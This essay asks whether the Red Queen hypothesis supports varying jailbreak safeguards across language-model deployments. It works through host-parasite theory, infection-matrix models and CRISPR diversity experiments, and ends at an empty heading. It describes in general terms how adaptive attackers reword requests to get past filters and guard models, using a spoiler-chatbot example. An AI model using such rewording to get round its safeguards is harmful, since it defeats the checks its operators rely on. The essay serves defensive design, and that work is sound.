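# Does the Red Queen Hypothesis Favour Diverse Defences Against Jailbreaks?

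## The Red Queen hypothesis and the defence of language models

The Red Queen hypothesis in evolutionary biology offers an explanation of why members of a species differ genetically and why so many species reproduce sexually. Parasites adapt to the most common host types around them. Hosts of rarer types escape much of the infection, so no single type takes over for good. Companies that run language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face a similar problem. They add safeguards against harmful requests, and some users keep looking for ways past them. A trick that works on one copy of a service will usually work on every identical copy. Operators might therefore benefit from varying their safeguards, as hosts vary in their genes, but whether the biology supports this depends on details of both subjects, starting with why sex needs explaining.

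### The cost of sex

In the 1970s, the British evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith calculated the reproductive disadvantage of sex, and Curtis Lively of Indiana University explains the calculation in *Why Sex?* (2024). In a population with separate sexes that is neither growing nor shrinking, each female leaves, on average, one son and one daughter. Suppose a mutation lets one female reproduce without mating, by making genetic copies of herself. Her two offspring are both daughters, and each of them has two daughters in turn. After two generations she has four granddaughters, while the average sexual female has one through her daughter.

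Suppose one such female lives among $N$ sexual individuals, of whom a fraction $r$ are female. In one generation her clone's share of the population grows by a factor of $(1+N)/(1+rN)$, which is close to $1/r$ when $N$ is large. With equal numbers of males and females, $r$ is one half and the share nearly doubles. Maynard Smith assumed that sexual and asexual females have the same number of offspring and that the offspring survive equally well. If asexual females do worse on either count, the disadvantage of sex is smaller.

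Gibson, Delph and Lively (2017), in *The two‐fold cost of sex*, measured the cost in a New Zealand freshwater snail that has both sexual and asexual forms. Over four years they stocked 24 outdoor tanks with 800 young snails each. The tanks had no waterfowl, which the snails' main parasites need to complete their life cycle. The asexual share began at 29 per cent and rose 1.60-fold in a generation. A twofold cost would produce less than a doubling here, because the asexual share has less room to grow when it is already large. If sex carries a cost $c$ and the asexual share starts at $q$, the expected growth is $c/(1+q(c-1))$, or about 1.55 for a twofold cost in these tanks. Their best estimate of $c$ was 2.14, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.81 to 2.55.

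In one of Lively's simulations, doubling let the descendants of a single clonal female displace 10,000 sexual animals in about 25 generations. Lively (2009), in *Antagonistic Coevolution and Sex*, put the time for a population of a million at under 50 generations. Whatever maintains sex must therefore act within tens of generations, which rules out slow changes of climate. It must also have a strong effect. Hamilton, Axelrod and Tanese (1990), in *Sexual reproduction as an adaptation to resist parasites (A Review)*, estimated that sex must bring a gain of up to twofold when males give their offspring little help.

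### How parasites could pay for it

Parasites can evolve quickly enough, and do enough harm, to cancel an asexual clone's twofold reproductive advantage over sexual females. Lively explains how in *The Ecological Hypotheses* (2024). In this argument, parasites come in several strains, and each strain can infect only one host genotype (genetic make-up). As the clone spreads, its genotype becomes the most common in the population. The strain that can infect it then meets more suitable hosts than any other strain does, so it multiplies. If infection badly damages a host's reproduction, the clone loses its advantage. Sexual females have offspring with many different genotypes, most of them rare, and the now common strain cannot infect the rare ones. The clone declines, another genotype becomes common, and the cycle starts again.

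Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a type does worse as it becomes more common. In Lively's simulations an infected female had one offspring and an uninfected female three, and the clone either died out or rose and fell repeatedly without ever eliminating the sexual population. When the clone was scarce, it was less infected than its sexual rivals, so parasites selected against sex during those periods. The disadvantage comes from being common rather than from cloning, so sex is only one way to avoid it. Lively concedes that if enough different clones accumulated, a varied population of clones could replace the sexual one. This helps the comparison with software, which can be varied even though it doesn't reproduce sexually.

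Variety can also help for a reason that does not involve parasites. The biologist George Williams compared sexual reproduction to buying different lottery tickets, and cloning to buying many copies of one ticket. If the weather changes at random, varied offspring spread the risk. But random weather does not make a common type more likely to fail, whereas under the Red Queen hypothesis the danger shifts to whichever type is common.

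Several biologists developed the idea. Donald Levin, a plant biologist, proposed in 1975 that pathogens and herbivores favour the reshuffling of genes in their host plants by continually adapting to them. John Jaenike added in 1978 that the advantage lies in producing rare genotypes, which need not be new, so an old genotype can become useful again. William Hamilton pointed to conflict between species in a 1975 book review and became the best-known advocate of the parasite version. Ramirez and Gibson (2026), in *Temperature Alters Specificity in a Host–Parasite Interaction*, judge the support for it substantial but note a standing objection. The argument requires infection to depend on the particular pairing of host and parasite, and a changing environment may disrupt those pairings.

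### Two meanings of "Red Queen"

The Red Queen hypothesis is named after a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes "all the running you can do" to stay in one place. Biologists use the name for two different claims, and the difference matters for defending language models.

Leigh Van Valen first used the name "Red Queen" in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. Solé (2022) recounts in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* that a species' chance of going extinct seemed not to depend on how long it had already existed. Van Valen proposed that because species evolve alongside one another, an improvement in one worsens the position of its neighbours, and each must keep changing to survive. In 1982, Graham Bell reused the name for the rise and fall of genotypes within a single population, the process that might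 maintain sexual reproduction. Bell's meaning is the one relevant to an argument for variety.

Van Valen's meaning fits an arms race just as well, and an arms race need not produce variety. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, separate three kinds of contest that go by the name:

- In the fluctuating kind, parasites track the common host genotype, rare genotypes gain, and many genotypes persist side by side.
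- In the escalatory kind, each side evolves more of the same thing, such as a stronger poison against a stronger antidote, and each improvement sweeps through its population.
- In the chase kind, hosts evolve novelties and parasites follow them. The successive sweeps reduce variety within a population while separate populations drift apart.

Only fluctuating contests give rare types lasting protection. A contest can also change from one kind to another. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which a bacterium and a virus that infects it escalated for a long time and then began to fluctuate, apparently because more resistance would have harmed the bacterium too much. If the contest over language models is mainly an escalation, the lesson from biology would be to build stronger safeguards, and the case for varied ones would need a different basis.

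### Jailbreaks and safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. A safeguard is any component that blocks or alters harmful requests or answers.

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that discusses its detective novels but must never reveal the culprit. Its only safeguard is a filter that blocks any question containing the word "murderer". A reader gets around the filter with a jailbreak, asking which character leaves in handcuffs in the last chapter, and the chatbot answers. The publisher then adds a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe, which here means free of spoilers or not. Another reader works out what the guard model misses and rewords the question until a version gets through. This reader is an adaptive attacker, someone who adjusts the attack to the particular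 defence. The filter also blocks a customer who asks how many of the novels have "murderer" in the title. This is a false refusal, in which the system declines to answer a harmless request.

Real safeguards come in more kinds than this, so an operator who wanted diverse defences would have several to choose from. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, covers detectors that look for signs of an attack in the text, preprocessing that swaps in synonyms or divides the input differently before it reaches the model, and adversarial training, in which developers train the model on examples of attacks.

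The Red Queen hypothesis is relevant to jailbreaks because attackers adapt. A parasite that could not evolve would pose no special danger to a common host, and the same is true of a fixed list of jailbreaks. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) criticises most safety evaluations for still running such a list once against an unchanging model, although an attacker who fails will keep adapting until something works.

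### Variety between deployments, and layering

Suppose a hundred bookshops put the publisher's chatbot on their websites. The publisher could use variety between deployments, so that some shops rely on a filter, others on a guard model and others on preprocessing. Alternatively, it could use layering, where every shop runs all three and a question must get past each of them to draw out a spoiler.

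People tend to call both "diverse defences", and the biological counterparts are quite different. Variety between deployments resembles a population of hosts with different genotypes. Layering resembles one host with several defences, say skin, fever and antibodies. (The matching is an inference from the biology; none of the works discussed here sets it out.)

The Red Queen hypothesis applies directly only to variety between deployments. Negative frequency-dependent selection depends on how common each type is, so it needs a population of hosts that differ from one another. A hundred shops with the same five layers of defence are a hundred identical hosts. An attacker may take months to find the first successful jailbreak, but the same jailbreak then works on the other ninety-nine shops. If each shop had a different single safeguard instead, every shop might be easy to break into, but each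 jailbreak would work on only one shop, provided that it did not transfer to the other safeguards.

Layering may still be an excellent idea, but the argument for it depends on whether an attack that passes one layer tends to pass the next, not on the frequency of host types in a population. An operator can also layer defences and vary them between deployments, by giving each deployment its own combination of layers. The Red Queen argument then applies to the differences between the combinations, however many layers each has.

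### From what selection does to what a designer should do

Even for variety between deployments, the hypothesis only describes what happens to genotypes when parasites evolve. Hosts do not choose their genotypes, and Lively adds that natural selection has no foresight. But an operator choosing a defence needs to know whether that choice reduces harm.

The rare-type advantage does not settle this, because it benefits rare hosts rather than the whole population. In the cycle Lively describes, the same genotypes become common and heavily infected in turn, with no net increase in resistance over time. Variety could persist this way without the population being any healthier. The claim that uniform populations suffer more disease, known as the monoculture effect, is separate and needs its own evidence. An operator responsible for all hundred shops should care about this second claim, since moving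 harm from one shop to another does not reduce the total.

Diversity can also lower the average yield. Lively asks his students to imagine that their family lives off one small garden, and to choose between a uniform crop with a high yield and a genetically varied crop with a lower one. Most choose the varied crop, and in *The Ecological Hypotheses* he reports that few change their minds even when he makes the uniform crop ten times as productive. He supports their choice with invented yields for five years of changing weather. The uniform crop yields 350, 400, 300, 100 and 50 units, an average of 240, while the varied crop averages 220. But the varied crop has the higher geometric mean, 219 to 184, because this measure multiplies the years together and so falls sharply after a bad one.

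The geometric mean is the right measure for reproduction, because each generation grows from the last and a single zero ends the line. It is less clearly right for an operator. If the harm from jailbreaks adds up from month to month, the ordinary average is the better guide, and the uniform crop has the higher ordinary average. The risk of an irreversible catastrophe would push the choice back towards variety. The choice depends on the kind of harm rather than on parasites, so we can't settle it from Lively's garden example.

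Attackers also differ from parasites in what counts as success. A parasite strain spreads by infecting many hosts, whereas an attacker who wants one forbidden answer needs only one deployment that will give it. A varied collection of safeguards may well include a weak one.

### Has anyone made the argument?

A search of the literature in December 2026 found no published argument for diverse defences against jailbreaks based on the Red Queen hypothesis in Bell's sense. Some AI papers use the name or the idea, but not to argue for varied safeguards. *RED QUEEN* (2024) describes a jailbreak attack and a matching safeguard, and gives the name to both. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), language models write programs that fight one another in the computer game Core War, and the name refers to perpetual adaptation. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (2026) applies Van Valen's idea to humans and AI evolving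 together.

Other researchers use the idea of coevolution without mentioning the Red Queen. *R²AI* (2025) proposes a single AI system, modelled on the immune system, that keeps adapting to new threats. This is closer to one host adapting during its lifetime than to a varied population. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, describes methods that alternate between training attackers and training defenders against each other. Some of these methods maintain a varied population of attacks, rather than of defenders, which developers use to strengthen the defender.

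The idea that uniformity is dangerous is older than language models. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2013) starts from the Irish potato famine, which was so severe partly because a disproportionate share of the crop was one variety. It then applies a diversity index from ecology to collections of software.

The closest work to the missing argument is *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026), which opens by observing that genetic diversity protects natural populations from deadly viruses. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask how many distinct attacks it takes to break a given share of a pool of models, and they report that the number falls when developers train the models on the outputs of a shared "teacher" model. They are concerned with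 variety between systems, not layering. But they vary only the models, not the safeguards around them, and they keep each pool fixed while they count the attacks. Their set-up leaves out the feedback that distinguishes the Red Queen argument, in which attackers shift towards whichever type has become common and the rare types benefit.

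## What the models of host and parasite predict

A rare host escapes the parasites that multiply on common hosts only if those parasites cannot also infect it. An infection matrix is a table showing which parasite types can infect which host types. Models of the evolution of sex have mostly used two such matrices, which lead to nearly opposite conclusions about whether being rare helps.

### Two infection matrices

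Suppose that two genes, A and B, decide whether an infection succeeds, and that each gene comes in two versions, or alleles, numbered 1 and 2. That makes four host genotypes, and four parasite genotypes with the same labels. In the matching-alleles model, a parasite infects only the host genotype that it matches:

| Parasite | Host A1B1 | Host A1B2 | Host A2B1 | Host A2B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1B1 | infects | – | – | – |
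| A1B2 | – | infects | – | – |
| A2B1 | – | – | infects | – |
| A2B2 | – | – | – | infects |

No host genotype is better than another in itself. A host's risk depends only on how common its matching parasite is.

In the gene-for-gene model, some parasite genotypes can infect many or all host genotypes. Allele 2 makes a host resistant. In a parasite, allele 2 overcomes the resistance that comes from the same gene. A host is safe if it has a resistant allele that the parasite cannot overcome:

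| Parasite | Host A1B1 | Host A1B2 | Host A2B1 | Host A2B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1B1 | infects | – | – | – |
| A1B2 | infects | infects | – | – |
| A2B1 | infects | – | infects | – |
| A2B2 | infects | infects | infects | infects |

The parasite in the bottom row infects every host. The hosts also differ in resistance, since all four parasites can infect A1B1 but only one can infect A2B2.

Agrawal and Lively (2002), in *Infection genetics*, describe a dispute between plant pathologists and invertebrate zoologists over how to model infection. Plant pathologists had built the gene-for-gene model from data on crops and their diseases. The zoologists preferred the matching-alleles model because it resembles how invertebrates tell their own tissue from foreign tissue. Most of the theory linking parasites to sex assumed matching alleles. In 1994 M. A. Parker simulated gene-for-gene infection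 and found that it would not select for sex, so parasites might not explain why so many plants cross-fertilise. Steven Frank argued in the same year that plant pathologists had interpreted their data using the gene-for-gene model without considering others, and that one form of matching alleles could produce similar-looking data.

### What rarity is worth

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the matrix. Suppose each host meets one parasite at random, and infection reduces the host's offspring by a share $s$. If a share $p$ of the parasites match the host, its fitness (its expected reproduction relative to an uninfected host's) is $1 - sp$.

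In a hypothetical contest between a common clone and a rare sexual type, 70 per cent of the parasites match the clone and 10 per cent match the sexual type. The clone produces no sons, so its score counts double.

- If infection is severe, with $s = 0.8$, the clone scores $2 \times 0.44 = 0.88$ and the sexual type scores 0.92. The clone loses ground.
- If infection is milder, with $s = 0.4$, the clone scores $2 \times 0.72 = 1.44$ against 0.96, and it spreads.

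The scores are equal when $s = 1/(2p_c - p_r)$, where $p_c$ is the share of parasites matching the clone and $p_r$ is the share matching the rare sexual type. In this example, $s$ is about 0.77. Even if every parasite matched the clone and none matched the sexual type, infection would have to reduce a host's offspring by more than half for the clone to lose.

This is a demanding condition, and the simulations that Lively reviews in *The maintenance of sex* (2009) also suggest that parasites must be common and must kill or sterilise their hosts before the hosts reproduce. Lively answers that the harm from an infection can vary. A clone produces no males, so a habitat can support more clonal animals than sexual ones. As the clone spreads, the population grows, food runs short and infected animals suffer more from the shortage than healthy ones.

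In one of Lively's simulations, an uninfected animal among $N$ others has $3.5 - 0.0001N$ offspring and an infected one has $3.5 - 0.00016N$. Infection reduces an animal's offspring by 40 per cent when there are 14,000 animals, and by 80 per cent when there are 20,000. Before the clone arrived, the reduction hovered around 40 per cent, too little to offset the disadvantage of reproducing sexually. As the clone spread, the reduction rose sharply, and sexual and clonal animals then coexisted, with the clone's numbers rising and falling. When Lively made infected animals still more sensitive to crowding, the clone died out.

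All of this assumes matching alleles. If a single parasite type infects every host, $p$ is 1 for both the clone and its rival, and each has a fitness of $1 - s$ before the doubling. Being rare then gives no advantage, and the clone always does twice as well as its rival, however harmful the parasite is.

Suppose now that a share $u$ of the parasites can infect every host and that the rest match as before, 70 per cent to the clone and 10 per cent to the sexual type. With $s = 0.8$, the clone scores $0.88 - 0.48u$ and the sexual type $0.92 - 0.72u$. The clone wins once $u$ exceeds one sixth, so universal parasites can reverse the outcome even when most parasites are still specialists.

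The counterpart of a universal parasite would be a universal jailbreak, one that works against every safeguard. None of the biologists discussed here compares parasites to jailbreaks. An operator has no twofold cost to make up, so the threshold of one sixth does not apply. But the benefit of running a rare safeguard would still shrink as universal jailbreaks spread, just as the benefit of being a rare host does with universal parasites. In the example, a rare host's fitness before the doubling exceeds a common host's by $s(1-u)(0.7-0.1)$, which falls linearly as universal parasites spread.

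### Between the two matrices

Most real infections may fit neither table exactly. Agrawal and Lively connect the two with a number, $a$, which is 0 for pure matching alleles and 1 for pure gene-for-gene. At values in between, a parasite does best on the host it matches and less well on the other hosts it could infect under gene-for-gene rules. At $a = 0.5$, the parasite A2B2 has full success on the host A2B2, half as much on hosts with one resistant allele and a quarter as much on the host with none. Barley scald, a fungal disease, seems to lie in this middle range. Agrawal and Lively cite a study in which some strains caused severe infections in only a few barley families, while others caused mild infections in many.

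Each simulation ran for 4,000 generations to settle, and the variation in the host's allele frequencies was then measured over the next 1,000. With pure gene-for-gene infection and no fitness penalty for resistance, the resistant alleles took over and the cycling stopped. A small shift towards matching alleles restarted it. Halfway between the two models, the swings were slightly larger than under pure matching alleles. So rare host types can still have an advantage when one parasite can infect every host, provided that this parasite does clearly worse on some hosts than the specialists do.

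They also compared hosts that reshuffled their genes a little with hosts that did not. Reshuffling generally raised long-run fitness only in the half of the range nearer to matching alleles. In the other half, the differences were smaller and went in both directions, perhaps because the cycles there are slower. So although variety keeps cycling across most of the range, sex is generally an advantage in only about half of it.

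*Host-Parasite Coevolutionary Dynamics with Generalized Success/Failure Infection Genetics* (Engelstädter, 2015) covers a much larger set of matrices. In the simplest version, clonal hosts face two parasite types, and each infection either succeeds or fails completely. If one parasite can infect every host, it takes over, and the differences among hosts have no effect on their survival. If one host resists both parasites, that host takes over. Lasting cycles require that some hosts are vulnerable only to the first parasite and others only to the second, and that no host resists both.

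These conditions are strict. For sexual hosts with a single relevant gene, Engelstädter reduced the 64 possible matrices to 24 distinct ones. Only two of these produced sustained cycles, one of them only under very strong selection, and both were versions of matching alleles. With two genes, most of the 17,676 distinct matrices led to a fixed or stable state, though many that fit neither standard model cycled.

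A stable state can still contain several genotypes, so variety can persist without cycles. But variety can persist simply because nothing selects against it. An operator who found that many kinds of safeguard had persisted together therefore could not infer that the variety was protecting anyone.

### Why a parasite would give up a useful ability

Under pure gene-for-gene rules, nothing seems to select against a parasite that can infect every host. Biologists who use the model usually assume that a parasite with the alleles that overcome resistance grows or spreads less well than one without them, and that resistance likewise puts a host at some disadvantage.

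With costs on both sides, Agrawal and Lively find that even a pure gene-for-gene system cycles:

1. The universal parasite is common. Resistance no longer stops infection but still costs something, so hosts without it have more offspring and resistant hosts become rare.
2. Most hosts are now easy to infect. Parasites that can overcome resistance pay for an ability they hardly need, and cheaper, narrower parasites replace them.
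3. Resistance works again, because few of the remaining parasites can overcome it. Resistant hosts spread.
4. Parasites that can overcome resistance regain the advantage, and the cycle restarts.

The second step is the important one for rare hosts. Parasites lose the ability to infect resistant hosts because those hosts have become rare.

In one setting of the models, each allele that overcomes resistance halves a parasite's success. The narrowest parasite has no such alleles and can infect only hosts without resistance. The universal parasite has two, so it can infect every host but does only a quarter as well on each as the narrowest parasite does on hosts without resistance. The narrowest parasite therefore does better overall when more than a quarter of the hosts have no resistance. If the alleles did not reduce success, the universal parasite would never do worse than the narrowest one.

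Agrawal and Lively list several studies that detected such costs and others that found none, possibly because costs are hard to detect when many genes are involved.

It is not obvious that jailbreaks carry a comparable disadvantage. An attacker can store an old jailbreak for years without making newer ones less effective. A rare safeguard might still gain some protection if attackers stop looking for new ways around it, or if a jailbreak that has to beat many safeguards at once is harder to write or easier to spot. But jailbreaks have no clear equivalent of the second step, in which the ability to beat a rare defence disappears from the parasite population.

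### Contests that keep variety and contests that use it up

Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three kinds of contest, which differ partly in what decides the outcome of an encounter. In a fluctuating contest, a few genes of large effect decide whether the parasite matches the host. A genotype that is bad this year can be good again later, so selection doesn't permanently favour any one genotype. Parasites tend to do better on hosts from their own area than on those from elsewhere.

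The outcome of an escalating contest, such as the one between poisonous newts and the snakes that eat them, depends on which side has more of some trait, usually one shaped by many genes. The contest can end in a stalemate or in the extinction of one side. It can also reverse when extreme traits do more harm than good to the organisms that have them, and then begin again.

In a chase, the parasite has to match the host, but many genes are involved and the host can escape in many directions. Crossbills and the pine cones they feed on seem to be in such a chase, with the shape of the bill following the shape of the cone.

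Only fluctuating Red Queen dynamics preserve variety within a population. A chase produces variety between populations, but not by rewarding rarity. Something similar could happen if many operators each patched their own service against their own attackers. Their safeguards would diverge without anyone planning it, while the copies within each service stayed identical.

Real contests often mix the three patterns. Brockhurst and colleagues describe wild flax and a rust fungus that infects it, where comparisons over large distances look like escalation and changes within a single population look like fluctuation. Which of these two patterns occurs can depend on how much resistance reduces the host's fitness. The bacterium and virus that escalated in nutrient-rich liquid fluctuated from the start in soil, where resistance reduced the bacterium's fitness more.

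### Preserving an array of genotypes

The best-known demonstration that parasites could make sex advantageous overall is a computer model by Hamilton and colleagues, in which parasites match hosts to varying degrees. They simulated 200 hosts, with a single gene deciding whether each was sexual or asexual. Sexual hosts had the full twofold reproductive disadvantage. To make the test hard, they gave the hosts a slow life cycle based on early human ancestors. No host bred before age 14, and about one in 14 died each year.

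The hosts carried between two and twelve species of parasite. Each species had 200 members and a generation of about a year. Every host picked up one parasite of each species every year. A closer match between the parasite's alleles and the relevant part of the host's genes helped the parasite and harmed the host. For example, if that part of the host's genes was 00110 and the parasite's alleles were 01111, they matched in three places out of five. Each year the 14 hosts with the worst total scores died.

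Each run began with equal numbers of sexual and asexual hosts and lasted 400 years. The sexual hosts usually either took over the population or died out. They took over more often when more genes took part in defence, and nearly always did in the most favourable settings. In one run of 7,000 generations, the population ended up entirely sexual and kept both versions of every resistance gene.

Hamilton and colleagues explain the result by picturing a light ball floating in water. The corners of a cube are marked on its surface, and a colony of one genotype lives at each corner. A colony grows heavier the longer it stays dry. Its weight represents the ill health that follows when a genotype becomes abundant and parasites adapt to it. The heaviest colony turns the ball until that colony goes under and drowns, and then the next heaviest begins to sink, so no clone can stay out of the water for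 long.

Sexual hosts with the same genotype die too, but their alleles survive in other combinations in other hosts, and mating can recreate the lost genotype. A lost clone can reappear only through the right mutations. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a host species needs to preserve "not one ideal genotype but rather an array". Sex does this by storing alleles that are harmful now but may be useful later. They contrast this with a rival theory in which sex helps a species get rid of mutations that are always harmful.

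Some assumptions in Hamilton and colleagues' model favour sex. Each year the lowest-ranked hosts die and the rest survive, however small the differences between them, and they report that sex did better under this rule than in runs without it. The model also assumes that no parasite can do well on every host. Sex did less well when the hosts' mutation rate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, because frequent mutation gave asexual hosts another way to recover lost genotypes.

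An operator could keep a range of safeguards much more simply by archiving retired ones. In the model, however, stored alleles regain their value because the parasites have evolved and no longer match them. An archived safeguard would regain its value only if attackers had lost or forgotten the jailbreaks that beat it, which again depends on whether keeping old abilities puts attackers at a disadvantage.

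### When parasites select against sex

Hamilton and colleagues showed that parasites can maintain sex in one kind of contest. Otto and Nuismer (2004), in *Species Interactions and the Evolution of Sex*, examined a broad range of genetic and ecological interactions between species and found that they typically select against sex. They argued that earlier work had supported the Red Queen hypothesis by looking at a narrow range of conditions. They accepted that species interactions favour sex under some circumstances but concluded that the hypothesis alone cannot explain why sex is so common.

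Otto (2009), in *The Evolutionary Enigma of Sex*, uses a game of poker to explain the difficulty. The winners of a round would rather keep their hands than shuffle their cards with someone else's. Similarly, a host that has survived to reproduce has a combination of genes that works, and sex breaks it up. Shuffling becomes attractive only if the rules of the game change often enough.

In models where each host has one copy of every gene, high rates of genetic reshuffling evolve only if good combinations of genes become bad ones, and vice versa, within about two to five generations. Change that fast requires strong selection, at least on the parasites. When conditions change more slowly, reshuffling is favoured only if the genes interact weakly and in a particular direction, but parasites usually make the interaction too strong.

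Animals and most plants have two copies of each gene, which adds another obstacle. In many models, a host with two different alleles is always better off because it can recognise more kinds of parasite. Sex splits up these pairs, which has no benefit because they never become unfavourable. Otto reports that in simulations with both effects, the splitting of pairs outweighed the other, and the amount of sex declined in many cases.

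Otto and Nuismer's result is a serious problem for the Red Queen as an explanation of sex, but much less of a problem for the case for variety. Lively observes in *The maintenance of sex* that biologists dispute whether parasites maintain sex, but not whether they help maintain genetic diversity. The poker analogy would apply only if an operator drew each deployment's layers at random from a common pool, because a filter and a guard model that work well together might each work badly in other combinations.

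Agrawal (2006), in *Similarity Selection and the Evolution of Sex*, replied that the unfavourable models wrongly assumed that hosts meet parasites at random. Offspring are more likely to meet parasites from their own mother, either because the parasites pass into her eggs or because they live where she lived. Parasites that infected the mother can infect her genotype, so a daughter with the same genes is at special risk. Agrawal calls this disadvantage of resembling one's mother similarity selection.

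Similarity selection is weak. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of parasites that a host meets from the population at large, and $\varphi\lambda$ the number it meets from its mother. Ordinary selection on the host's own genotype is proportional to $\lambda$. Similarity selection is proportional to $\varphi\lambda^2$, because the mother must be infected and her parasites must then infect her offspring. If only a small share of encounters involve the mother's parasites, similarity selection has little influence on which hosts survive.

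Even weak similarity selection can have a large influence on how much sex evolves. A gene that increases sex spreads or declines through its association with other genes under selection. Ordinary selection acts on associations among genes within one individual, which are weak because sex keeps breaking them up, whereas similarity selection acts on the resemblance between mother and offspring, which is strong because of inheritance. In Agrawal's approximation, if ordinary selection has a small strength of order $\xi$, similarity selection of order $\xi^2$ has a comparable effect on the evolution of sex. For example, if ordinary selection is about 1 per cent, similarity selection of about 0.01 per cent would be enough to matter.

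Agrawal's simulations confirmed that parasites select against sex when encounters are random, but that a modest bias can reverse this. In one setting, where a host met one parasite from its mother for every ten from elsewhere and infection did little harm, more sex evolved in 90 per cent of runs. Very harmful parasites favoured sex less, because infected mothers left few offspring to infect. In the gene-for-gene version, parasites favoured sex even when the bias was very low. But Agrawal's models don't include the twofold cost of sex. He thinks parasites may be unlikely to offset all of it, and claims only that they often reduce it rather than add to it.

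The reply also changes why it helps to be different. Under similarity selection, a host benefits from being unlike its mother, even if its genotype is common in the population. *Transmissible cancers and the evolution of sex under the Red Queen hypothesis* (2020) models cancers that spread between hosts, and includes a case in which similarity selection favours sex even though the genotypes are not cycling. For an operator, the nearest counterpart is an attacker who has just broken one deployment and tries the same jailbreak on the next. The second deployment would benefit from differing from the first, even if its own safeguard were the most widely used.

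### Varied clones in place of sex

The formula $1 - sp$ also shows why a varied set of clones could replace a sexual population, as Lively concedes. Suppose that ten clones are equally common and that each matches a tenth of the parasites. With $s = 0.8$, the rarity of each clone gives it a fitness of 0.92, the same as the rare sexual type in the earlier example, and the clones' twofold advantage raises this to 1.84.

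Such a collection could build up by itself. Each time a mutation makes a sexual female's offspring asexual, it creates a clone with one of the many genotypes in the sexual population, and the next such mutation may create a clone with another. When Lively and Howard simulated this in *Selection by parasites for clonal diversity and mixed mating* (1994), clones with different resistance genotypes accumulated through repeated mutation, and a moderately diverse set of them could drive out the sexual population they came from. In *Through the Looking Glass I. Why Cross Fertilize*, the book that contains *The Ecological Hypotheses*, Lively treats this as a general weakness of any theory that explains sex by the advantage of being rare. King, Jokela and Lively note in *Parasites, sex, and clonal diversity in natural snail populations* that selection against common genotypes might maintain a high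 diversity of clones as well as sex.

The genetic variety that sex produces can even work against sex more directly. *Diversity and the maintenance of sex by parasites* (2015) starts from the finding that parasites spread less easily among genetically diverse hosts. If this variety keeps infection low, an asexual clone living among sexual hosts also suffers less from parasites, and its faster reproduction may be enough to eliminate the sexual hosts.

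Sexual populations have some advantages over a set of clones. Parasites repeatedly reduce a common clone to very low numbers, and chance can then eliminate the members with the fewest harmful mutations. A clone cannot easily recover these less mutated genomes, so harmful mutations accumulate, a process known as Muller's ratchet. Lively suggests that this could help eliminate clones that parasites have already made scarce. A set of clones also needs new clones to appear often enough to replace those that disappear, so the sexual population may survive if mutations to asexuality are rare.

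Neither advantage matters much for software. Copying a safeguard does not introduce harmful mutations, and an operator can restore a discarded version without waiting for a lucky mutation. But variety among clones helps only if each parasite can infect just a few of them. If one parasite could infect all ten, their genetic differences would not protect any of them.

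## Experiments and field studies of host diversity

In some bacteria, each cell's immunity depends on a short piece of DNA that its neighbours may not have, so a virus that can infect one cell may be unable to infect the next. Biologists can choose the mix of these bacteria they grow and observe what happens to a virus.

### Bacteria with different immune memories

Many bacteria resist viruses with an immune system called CRISPR-Cas. When a virus infects a cell, the cell can copy a short piece of the virus's DNA, called a spacer, into its own chromosome. If a virus with the same sequence enters later, the cell recognises it from the spacer and destroys its DNA. Daughter cells inherit the spacers. Different cells usually copy different pieces of the same virus, so a population that has survived an infection contains many different spacers. A virus can escape any one spacer through a single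 mutation in the matching sequence.

Van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016), in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, infected the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with the virus, which died out in five days even though escape is so easy. In bacteria whose CRISPR system they had disabled, the virus lasted for all 30 days of the experiment.

To find out whether the variety of spacers explained this, they took 48 clones that were immune to the virus and grew them alone or in equal mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or 48. Every clone appeared equally often at each level of diversity. Each population grew alongside a rival strain that resisted the virus through an altered cell surface instead. The researchers then added a billion virus particles and took samples for three days.

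The virus stayed abundant in 44 of the 48 populations that contained a single clone. In 43 of them, escape mutants, which could infect the clone, appeared within two days. These mutants were scarcer in the mixtures, and none appeared in mixtures of 24 or 48 clones. The virus quickly died out in the 48-clone mixture, which the researchers tested six times. The rival strain outcompeted the single clones on average but lost to the mixtures. Relative to the rival, the 48-clone mixture was on average 11 times as fit as the single clones.

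A simplified calculation shows why mixing helps. Suppose all the bacteria carry the same spacer, and a mutant virus that escapes it infects $R$ new cells for every cell it kills. In an even mixture of $n$ clones with different spacers, only one cell in $n$ carries that spacer, so the mutant infects about $R/n$ new cells and declines if $n$ is greater than $R$. The other cells also destroy any virus that enters them. A virus with mutations against several spacers would do better, but it would have to acquire them while its numbers were falling.

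A mixture might also succeed just because it includes one clone that the virus cannot beat. No escape mutant ever appeared against five of the clones, so the researchers compared each mixture with its own best member grown alone. The mixtures still had a growth advantage of about 50 per cent. In a similar experiment with 44 clones of another bacterium, *Streptococcus thermophilus*, diversity also made the virus less persistent.

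*Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems* (Chabas, Müller and colleagues, 2022) simulated outbreaks in bacteria that started with no spacers against the virus. When one mutation was enough to escape a spacer, the virus always survived if the bacteria acquired spacers at a rate below roughly one to five per 100,000 infections, and always died out above that threshold. Higher acquisition rates gave the bacteria a greater variety of spacers.

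They also simulated a type of CRISPR system that viruses can hardly ever escape by mutation. In that case the bacteria mainly needed to acquire one working spacer, and variety mattered much less. By analogy, an operator gains most from varying the safeguards that attackers can get around with small changes to a jailbreak. Using the same safeguard everywhere may do little harm if it is very hard to adapt to.

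### Attacking what the cells share

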